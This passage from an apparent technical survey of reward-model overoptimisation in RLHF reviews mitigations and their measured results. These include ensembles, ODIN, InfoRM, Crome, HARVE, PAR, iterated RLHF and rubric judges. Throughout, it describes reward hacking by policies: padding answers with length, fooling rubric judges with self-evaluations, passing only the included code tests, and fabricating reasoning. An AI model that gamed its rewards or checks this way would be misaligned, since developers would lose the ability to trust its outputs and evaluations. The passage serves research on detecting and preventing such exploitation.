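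The same bound limits the true reward lost by choosing with the ensemble. The selected response has the highest combined score, so the best candidate's true reward can exceed its true reward by at most the difference between their errors. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest, which on average is no more than 2√(2v log N).

With a single model whose errors have variance 1, the first bound is 3.03 for N = 100. Using ten such models, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, reduces the bound to 2.25, but increasing N to 10,000 then raises it to 3.18. Even an unlimited number of these models would allow as much overrating at N = 10,000 as a single model does at N = 100.

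These are upper limits, and actual losses may be much smaller. They also depend on the errors still averaging zero and having light tails on the responses being searched. That is plausible when best-of-N samples from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses on which the reward models may all be wrong in the same direction, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim that their guarantee covers this case.

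### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the reward models' shared error cannot be estimated from their scores without further assumptions. Each score is the sum of the true reward and that model's error. If h is any function of the response that averages zero, adding h to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score unchanged. Anything a developer could calculate from the scores therefore stays the same, even though the shared error has changed.

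Five reward models may all give lists an extra point because people value lists that much, or because all five score them too highly. The scores are identical in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The anchor could be a program that checks answers or a judge outside the ensemble.

If the anchor is imperfect and measures q + η instead of q, subtracting it from the scores adds −η to every model's estimated error. The anchor's mistakes then look exactly like errors that the models share, and they inflate the estimated variance by Var(η).

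Using two anchors can keep an anchor's own error variance out of the estimate. The developer estimates the ensemble's error z once with each anchor, getting z − η₁ and z − η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are the anchors' errors, and calculates the covariance of the two estimates. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of z, this covariance equals Var(z). In a simulation with four models, the true variance was 0.625. A single anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

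### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first tested panels drawn from five open reward models: three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A separate Llama-based reward model was the anchor, and two small language models wrote 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts. A panel of four that included all three families had an effective size of only about 1.5.

Compared with using a single DeBERTa model, averaging the panel's scores reduced the overrating of selected answers by 33% for one writer and 46% for the other, but the loss in quality relative to the best available answer shrank by only 10% and 16%. This audit used a single anchor, whose errors look like errors shared by the panel's models, so the panel's true effective size may be higher. The audit also tested only one panel of four, so part of the change may be due to which models were added.

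A second audit avoided both problems. It covered all 31 possible panels of the five models and used school mathematics problems, where exact answers define quality. Each of the 120 test problems had 32 candidate answers, and 44 problems had at least one correct candidate. The mean of all five models selected a correct answer on 12 problems. The minimum, the variance-based penalty and a weighting based on error correlations each did so on 13, and the single model that did best on separate data did so on 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

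On average, using five reward models instead of one raised the share of problems where the selected answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced overrating. But the language model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right, so results may differ with stronger models.

Neither audit shows that the two-anchor correction works in practice. For the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used the exact answers and a reward model as anchors, and combined the correction with a guarantee on the error of the selected answer. With only 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. The guarantee never ruled out the largest possible error, and they calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

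Open-ended questions have no exact answers to anchor the reward. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families on such questions and found a rank correlation of −0.21 between the models' scores. The correlation should have been positive if both models had measured quality with independent errors, so at least one was a poor anchor.

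## Making the reward itself harder to exploit

If every reward model in an ensemble overrates long answers, so does the ensemble. A developer can instead train or edit a reward model so that length affects its score less. A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before training the policy on them, so that raising an already high score adds little to the reward.

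### Length bias and ODIN

Length is the best-studied misleading feature. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Some long answers are better, but a reward model can learn to give credit for length itself. An ordinary reward model agreed with people on 86.8% of the pairs in which they preferred the longer response, but on only 39.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than guessing.

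The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. Chen and colleagues found that this helped, but the size of the penalty needs tuning, and the relationship between reward and length can change as the policy changes.

Their own method, ODIN, changes the reward model. A reward model normally ends in a linear layer, called a head, which turns its internal features into one score. ODIN has two heads that use the same features, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Together they have to predict people's choices:

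P(A preferred to B) = σ( [r_Q(A) + r_L(A)] − [r_Q(B) + r_L(B)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Two further terms in the training loss separate the heads. One is

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

which reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head is uncorrelated with it. The other penalises overlap between the two heads' weights. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises the policy on r_Q alone. The length head is useful during training because it can account for the choices that length predicts, so the quality head doesn't have to.

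| Reward model | Correlation with length | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the overlap penalty | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Full ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy, but the last two columns show that much of the bias remained. They imply that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs and full ODIN in about 73%, while people preferred the longer response in 66%. The correlation can still be zero because it covers responses to many different prompts. A policy has to choose among responses to the same prompt, and there the quality head still tended to favour the longer one.

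ODIN nevertheless produced better policies. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. Because GPT-4 also favours long answers, they compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. ODIN's policies scored higher than policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even when training on the ordinary model included tuned length penalties and limits on the reward. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts in each comparison and also preferred ODIN's, especially at the greatest length tested.

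ODIN did much worse in a later test. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on an ODIN reward model for one pass through the data. The policy's answers became about four times as long, and it won none of its comparisons with the reference policy. The model and data differed from those in the original experiments, so this isn't an exact replication, but it shows that a policy can still become extremely verbose even when its reward model was trained to ignore length.

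### InfoRM's bottleneck and its outliers

A developer using ODIN has to know in advance that length is a problem. InfoRM, which Miao, Ding and colleagues describe in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), is designed to discard irrelevant features without the developer having to identify them first.

InfoRM first compresses each response into a short list of numbers, its code, and then computes the reward from the code alone. The network doesn't produce the code directly. It produces a mean and a variance for each number, and training draws the number at random from the corresponding normal distribution. For each comparison, training maximises

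log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − β · [KL(chosen code ‖ N) + KL(rejected code ‖ N)]

where N is a fixed distribution in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1. If the network gives every response those values, the KL terms are zero, but the code then contains no information about the response. Encoding a detail has a cost. Giving one number a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, costs 0.82 nats. The network therefore gains from encoding a detail only if it improves the predictions by more than β times its cost.

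InfoRM's bottleneck can remove patterns that don't help predict people's choices, but length does help predict them. In the OpenAssistant data, always guessing that people preferred the longer response would be right 66% of the time. InfoRM can't separate choices based on length from choices based on content. It is therefore better suited to removing accidental patterns in a limited dataset than biases that the labellers share.

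Miao and colleagues also use the codes as a warning sign. They encode a sample of the reference policy's responses, and calculate the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the codes. For a new response with code s, they calculate the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) )

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how unusual a response's code is, given how much codes usually vary in each direction. A shift of 3 counts as a distance of 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3, but as 6 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the codes are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so a developer can set a threshold that only 1% of the reference policy's responses should exceed. The share of the trained policy's responses above that threshold is the Mahalanobis outlier probability. If it rises well above 1%, the policy is producing unusual responses,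 and the developer can stop training or change its settings.

Training can also subtract γD from the reward, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, which restricts the probabilities of exact wordings, this penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the codes stay in the normal range. Miao and colleagues prove that subtracting γD is equivalent to a form of pessimism applied to the codes.

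They tested the method on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On all 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were much further from the reference policy's responses than normal ones were. But the bottleneck alone did not always beat a KL penalty. On a set of safety prompts, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with InfoRM won 31.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 35.5%. With the distance penalty added, it won 35.5% and lost 20.6%. GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses and judged these comparisons, so the tests would probably miss a mistake that GPT-4 shares with the reward models.

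A response can be far from the others without being bad. A policy that found a much better way to answer could also trigger the warning, while an exploit that resembles ordinary answers might not. *InfoRM* (2024), which introduced the method, adds that the warning may not work for ordinary reward models, because outliers among their internal features are not necessarily overoptimised responses.

### Training on altered answers

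Another approach is to show the reward model what should change its score and what shouldn't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. Each original is paired with its rewrite, and the better version is labeled "preferred", which teaches the reward model to respond to quality.

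A second set of pairs teaches it to ignore everything else. Crome takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect the score. The loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when Δ = 0. Nobody has to list the misleading features, because any pair of answers is likely to differ in many of them.

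Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Bradley–Terry comparisons from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, and it did slightly worse than RRM on both ordinary and difficult chat questions.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested reward models on inputs with changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but the changes still reduced its accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

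In best-of-N tests, Crome's choice from 4 responses beat an ordinary reward model's choice in 28.1% of cases and lost in 13.9%. With 32 responses, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Crome's lead grew because there were fewer ties. Excluding ties, it won 67% of comparisons in both tests. Choosing from 32 responses puts only mild optimization pressure on a reward model, and the paper reports no reinforcement learning with the new reward models.

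The supporting theory shows that, in an idealised setting, the number of altered examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one attribute that matters, and that misleading features don't change as a result. Real rewrites often break the second assumption, since making an explanation clearer may also make it longer. The ties are meant to compensate for this, but a reward model could learn to ignore length when an answer is off-topic and still reward length when the answer is relevant.

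### Editing the reward head

Retraining a reward model for every new exploit is slow, so *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the existing model instead. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of their final internal features, r = w · h, where h lists the features and w is the head's weights. HARVE changes only w.

The developer needs pairs consisting of a good answer and a flawed one that exploits a particular weakness. HARVE keeps the pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed answer higher, averages the difference in features between flawed and good answers, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction v in which the model's features move when the exploit succeeds. The edit for one direction is

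w_new = w − α(w · v)v

If there are several exploits, HARVE does the same for the whole space that their directions span.

For example, suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and confident tone, each with a weight of 1. A good answer has features (2, 1) and scores 3. A flawed answer has features (1, 3) and scores 4. The flawed answer's features minus the good answer's are (−1, 2). With α = 1, the edit changes the weights to (1.2, 0.6), and both answers score 3. With α = 1.25, the weights are (1.25, 0.5), so the good answer scores 3 and the flawed one 2.75.

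When α is 1, movement in the exploit's direction does not change the reward, and a higher α makes that movement lower the reward. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for the eight reward models they tested, so every edit penalised movement in that direction instead of only removing the bias. That could lower the scores of good answers that share features with the exploits.

Their benchmark has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, many of them in legal and policy questions. They used 236 pairs to find the exploit directions and choose α, and tested the method on the other 967. In the professional questions, the flawed answers were almost exactly as long as the good ones, so length didn't cause the errors there. When the exploit was to remove necessary caveats from an answer, a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the good answer in only 21% of pairs.

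Liu and colleagues targeted the three or four professional categories on which each reward model did worst. They report that HARVE raised accuracy on these by an average of 21.1 percentage points, although their results for the individual models average 24.0. HARVE beat fine-tuning on the same examples for all eight models. On the other categories, accuracy rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points. Most models also improved on a separate benchmark, but the researchers considered that benchmark when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test.

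These tests used fixed pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on an edited reward model, so nobody yet knows how quickly a policy would find exploits in other directions.

All four methods depend on a judgement about which features are misleading. ODIN's developer identifies length as misleading, and HARVE's developer supplies examples of exploits. Crome relies on a language model's list of what matters, while InfoRM treats a feature as irrelevant if it doesn't help predict the labels. The preference comparisons can't confirm these judgements, because they look the same whether people chose longer answers for their detail or only because they looked thorough.

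### Why a bounded reward helps

A developer who can't identify the proxy reward's errors can still reduce the benefit of exploiting them. Wang and colleagues include bounding and reshaping the reward among the ways to stop optimisation from amplifying a proxy's small flaws. Fu and colleagues compared several such methods and concluded that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off.

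They give two reasons for limiting the reward. First, in their experiments, win rates fell once the proxy reward passed a certain level (about 6 in one set of runs), so very high scores were unreliable. Second, large rewards disrupt PPO, which trains a second network, called the critic, to predict future reward and updates the policy using the difference between actual and predicted reward. Large, variable rewards are hard to predict, and poor predictions can make the updates too large. A limit also rules out the heavy-tailed rewards that can make a KL penalty ineffective.

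Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with one from the reference policy:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the response's proxy score and r_ref is the score of the reference response to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the new response. The developer can average this probability over several reference responses, but one was enough in the experiments.

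At the start of training, r is close to r_ref, where the sigmoid σ is steepest. Raising the score from 0 to 1 above r_ref increases the reward by 0.23, while raising it from 5 to 6 above r_ref increases the reward by only 0.004. Training therefore pushes the policy strongly to improve ordinary responses and very weakly to raise scores that are already high.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO on each kind of reward. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the reference policy, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The "best checkpoint" is the version of the policy with the highest win rate on separate test prompts.

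| Reward | Win rate after one pass | Win rate at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to a running range | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| WARM (averaged reward models) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The right-hand column shows almost no benefit from any of the methods, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would do about as well with the unmodified reward. PAR's advantage is that the timing matters much less. It also remained effective during a second pass through the data, while WARM and minimum–maximum rescaling did not.

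Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the average score, so the upper limit rose with the policy's scores. Chen and colleagues had more success with fixed limits, though these needed careful tuning and a very tight limit hindered learning. The log-sigmoid reward has a fixed upper limit but no lower limit, and the win rate still dropped, which suggests that an upper limit alone isn't enough.

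These results may be due as much to PPO as to errors in the reward model. A win rate near zero is a much more severe failure than the gradual decline that Gao and colleagues measured. When Fu and colleagues switched to GRPO, even the unmodified reward caused no reward hacking. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but so did the proxy reward. Fu and colleagues suggest that training stayed stable because GRPO has no critic.

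### Limits for composite rewards

Some developers use several reward models for different aspects of quality, such as relevance and fluency, and add up their scores. This differs from an ensemble, whose members all estimate the same thing. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied overoptimisation of these composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023).

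Each component of the reward has a point beyond which raising its score no longer improves the answers. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between the components change where these points lie, so they can't be found by studying each component separately. For example, if relevance and fluency tend to rise together, optimising one also moves the other towards its limit.

A fixed weighted sum doesn't take account of these points. If relevance has a positive weight, more relevance score always earns more reward. Moskovitz and colleagues instead use constraints to keep each component within its useful range. One way to write this is to keep the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing each component's average score Jᵢ to its target θᵢ. Training then maximises

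Σ μᵢ · (Jᵢ − θᵢ) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and adjusts the weights μᵢ as it goes. If a component is below its target, its weight rises. If it is above, its weight falls, and training puts less effort into raising it. The developer therefore has to choose targets instead of weights.

Finding the targets requires information about true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes applying the method to a single learned reward model. The researchers trained policies without a KL penalty, plotted the reward model's score against a gold model's, and found the point where the gold score stopped improving. They repeated this several times and used the most cautious result. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a search that finds the points during a single training run, but it still needs some measure of quality.

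The constraint applies to an average, so it can miss extreme responses. With a target of 5, one policy could score 5 on every response, while another scores 4 on 90% of them and 14 on the rest. Both policies meet the target, but the second may be exploiting the reward model in one response out of ten. PAR avoids this problem by limiting the reward of each response separately.

### What a cap leaves unchanged

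Bounding the reward can greatly reduce the incentive to exploit large errors. Suppose ordinary answers score 0, good answers score 2 and an exploit scores 8, all relative to the reference response. Under PAR, their rewards are 0.50, 0.88 and almost 1.00. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of a good answer over an ordinary one by a factor of 45, and the odds of the exploit over a good answer by a factor of about 3. Getting the same 45-fold improvement from the raw scores would require a weight of about 0.525, which would raise the odds of the exploit over a good answer by a factor of about 90,000.

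The exploit still has the highest reward under PAR, because the sigmoid always rises and so never changes the order of responses to a prompt. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the optimal policy still converges on the exploit. Best-of-N also returns the same response with or without PAR. A hard ceiling gives all responses above it the same reward, so it can't rank a good answer above an exploit if both are over the ceiling.

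Small errors also remain, because the sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero. In the earlier three-response example, the proxy rewards were 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the worst response had the highest. Applying PAR with a reference score of 0.45 shrinks the differences between them to about a quarter, which has the same effect as making λ four times larger. The worst response still overtakes the best one, but at a λ of about 0.008 instead of 0.031.

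## Renewing the proxy, or replacing it with checks

As optimisation moves the policy away from the responses its reward model was trained on, a developer can collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. On some tasks, the developer can replace the learned reward model with checks against a known answer, a set of tests or a list of criteria.

### Sampling, labelling and retraining in rounds

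Iterated RLHF repeats the usual pipeline:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. Labellers choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer retrains the reward model, either on the new comparisons alone or on old and new together.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and the next round begins.

When the rounds are so short that labelling runs alongside training, researchers usually call the method online RLHF.

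The earlier three-response example shows why new samples help. The reference policy writes the overrated response, C, only 2% of the time, so about 39 of every 1,000 pairs sampled from it compare C with a different response. After optimisation at λ = 0.02, the policy writes C 86% of the time, and the number of such pairs rises to about 240 in every 1,000. If labellers prefer A in those pairs, the reward model gets much more evidence that C's score is too high.

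New samples can also be too narrow. If the policy wrote C every time, labellers would compare identical responses and the reward model would learn nothing. Even if the policy wrote C 86% of the time, a batch of 2,000 responses would almost certainly not include B. The reference policy writes B half the time, but a reward model trained from scratch on that batch alone would have no basis for scoring it.

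### Pooling the data and restarting the policy

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of a gold-model experiment. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

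The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. After three rounds, most methods gained little from a fourth set of 1,000 labels. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

Wolf and colleagues tested three choices a developer must make in each round. The first is which comparisons to train on. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, did somewhat worse but still clearly beat the first round, where gold scores turned negative beyond about 200 nats. A reward model trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons has no more data than the first round's model, so its advantage must come from which responses the gold model labelled.

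The extra benefit of pooling is harder to interpret, because the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and more data reduces overoptimisation regardless of pooling. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy. The first round was also a weak baseline, since Gao's reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer who starts with a good reward model may gain less from further rounds.

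The next choice is whether to keep the reward models from earlier rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights across rounds was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, taking the mean or minimum of the scores performed almost as well as pooling the data.

The developer also has to decide which weights the policy starts from in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between a round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but the results stayed below those from restarting, and the worst runs still didn't recover. However, restarting discards the previous round's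 training, which limits how far the policy can improve.

Ideally, the rounds would converge to a reward model that stays the same after retraining on the responses of a policy optimised against it, but nothing guarantees this. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. In the three-response example at λ = 0.02, lowering C's score by just 0.1 cuts its probability from 86% to 4%.

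### Collecting data where the policy exploits the proxy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a theoretical reason for sampling from the current policy. They study learned simulators, in which a developer might train a robot before using it in the real world. A policy can exploit a simulator's errors just as a language model exploits a reward model's. Dann and colleagues therefore judge a simulator by its largest error in predicting any policy's performance, instead of by its average accuracy. For a reward model, the same objective is

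min over r̂ of max over π of |J(π, r*) − J(π, r̂)|

where J is average reward, r* the true reward and r̂ the proxy, as before.

Like the earlier bound on a policy's average error, their guarantee depends on w, the largest factor by which the policy makes any response more common than it is in the data. In the million-to-one example, w is a million if all the data come from the reference policy, but at most 2 if half come from the optimised policy. A small average error would then give a useful guarantee for that policy, but not for the next one, which trains on a revised reward and may favour different responses.

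Dann and colleagues train a second policy to find a simulator's weak points, using the simulator's error as its reward. A computer can measure that error by comparing the simulator's predictions with what happens. Measuring a reward model's error requires human judgements, so in their version for RLHF the policy maximises the proxy instead, and people correct the results. This search is weaker than the one in the theory, because maximising the proxy leads the policy to responses that the proxy overrates, but not to good responses that the proxy underrates.

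The experiments cover only simulated control tasks, not language models. In five environments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in difficult regions that the original data had mostly missed. In one of the five, a pendulum, the average error rose because the simulator became less accurate elsewhere. On four other benchmark tasks, policies trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best achievable performance, while those trained in a standard simulator failed on three of the four. The algorithm could take as many measurements as it needed, whereas in RLHF every measurement requires a label.

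### When a model supplies the new labels

To save that cost, developers often have a language model make the comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that this optimises the policy towards one model's approximation of human preferences, including its blind spots. Further rounds can correct the reward model where it differs from the labelling model, but they can't correct the labelling model's own errors. Wolf's experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the same gold model supplied the labels and the final scores.

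*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model up to date without outside labels. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes a response. An added attention layer picks out relevant parts of the hidden states and mixes them into the reward model's features before the head computes the score. The hidden states get more weight in the mix as training goes on.

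After each policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the scoring head, which makes frequent updates practical by limiting the compute they need. For each prompt, it trains on the pair of responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, labelling the higher-scored one as the winner. A second loss term encourages one response in each group to stand out from the rest.

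Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. The win rate was 28.4% with a fixed reward model and 34.5% with R2M. It was only 25.4% when they replaced the hidden states with random noise, so the states seem to carry useful information. With R2M, the reward model's accuracy on separate preference data rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Answers were about 8% shorter than with the fixed reward model, so padding doesn't explain the improvement.

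Training a reward model on its own scores is risky, though. When Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring head this way, without the hidden states, the win rate rose from 28.4% to 31.0% on dialogue but fell from 75.3% to 66.9% on summarisation. Full R2M raised the summarisation win rate to 81.6%. In the three-response example, C scores highest and B lowest, so this procedure would label C the winner and reinforce the original error. Hidden states can prevent this only if they contain evidence of quality that the reward model's own features lack.

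R2M also moved the policy further from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues take the higher win rates as a sign that R2M resists overoptimisation. But they didn't track an independent measure of quality as the KL divergence grew, so the point at which R2M would start to fail is unknown.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can score the output, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running tests on code. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike a reward model, this kind of checker doesn't become less accurate as the policy's outputs change during training, because a correct answer is still correct however unusual the working is.

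Replacing the proxy with checks narrows the target. A check on the final answer ignores how the policy got there, so a valid proof and an invented argument can earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this encourages models to guess, fabricate reasoning or misuse tools. Code can also pass tests by handling only the inputs they include. Models that learn to exploit tests may misbehave in other ways.

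Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy answers half the problems correctly, about 5% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it answers only 1% correctly, 83% of the rewarded answers are wrong, and training mostly reinforces the features that got them accepted. The policy may then learn to produce more wrong answers with those features, which would raise the checker's error rate above 5%.

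### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Most questions have no single right answer. A rubric divides the quality of an answer into separate criteria, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

R = [Σ w · g over desirable criteria + Σ |w| · (1 − g) over undesirable criteria] / Σ |w|

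where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor and 3 for recommending fluids. Recommending antibiotics has a weight of −2, which is scored by giving 2 points to answers that don't recommend them. An answer that explains when to see a doctor, omits fluids and recommends antibiotics scores 5/10. An answer that gets all three right scores 10/10, even if it makes a false claim that the rubric doesn't cover.

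Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. They compared a weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then measured what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

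| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

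The last two columns can't be compared directly, because one is a share of all criteria and the other a share of new credits. Some of the rise could also occur without the policy exploiting the judge, because chance errors by the judge may make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off.

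Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of exploitation with the weaker judge.

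In 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, three mistakes were about equally common: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds. A better judge need not be very large, since the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS agreed with the panel on more than 90% of criteria in both subjects.

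### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the original model and from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

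On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy wrote much longer answers that made more claims, including more incorrect ones. A dislike of long answers can't fully explain the panel's verdict, because the answers also became less accurate.

The weights may explain why this happened. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent. With training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain is worth about 13.4 points out of 100 and the loss about 0.2. Even failing every criterion of the second kind would lose only about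 4.4 points relative to the average before training. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether changing the weights would solve the problem.

In the comparisons without a rubric, the stronger judge still reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the original model was preferred in all four runs.

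These results rely on language models as the reference. The panel members matched human experts about as well as experts match one another, but they may share errors with the training judges. Each configuration also had only one training run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in the judge, so they know which errors the policy can exploit and can identify when it starts exploiting them.

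A fixed rubric can also miss faults that appear only during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and others, who saw policies fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers, and who proposed new criteria to penalise such tricks. Other researchers update the rubric during training by comparing pairs of responses. Anyone testing such a remedy must check that it doesn't merely slow training, since a policy that has learned less will also have exploited the rubric less. *Rubric Dropout* checks for this by tracking the full training reward alongside a stronger judge's scores.

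## Detecting exploitation during training, and acting on it

The proxy reward can rise because a policy is improving or because it is exploiting errors in the reward model, so developers need other evidence to tell which. Before training, they can test the reward model on answers of known quality. During training, they can also use signals such as an outside judge's scores or the reasoning the policy writes before it answers. All of these signals are also proxies, and a policy can learn to exploit them once they influence training.

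### Benchmarks and the policies they predict

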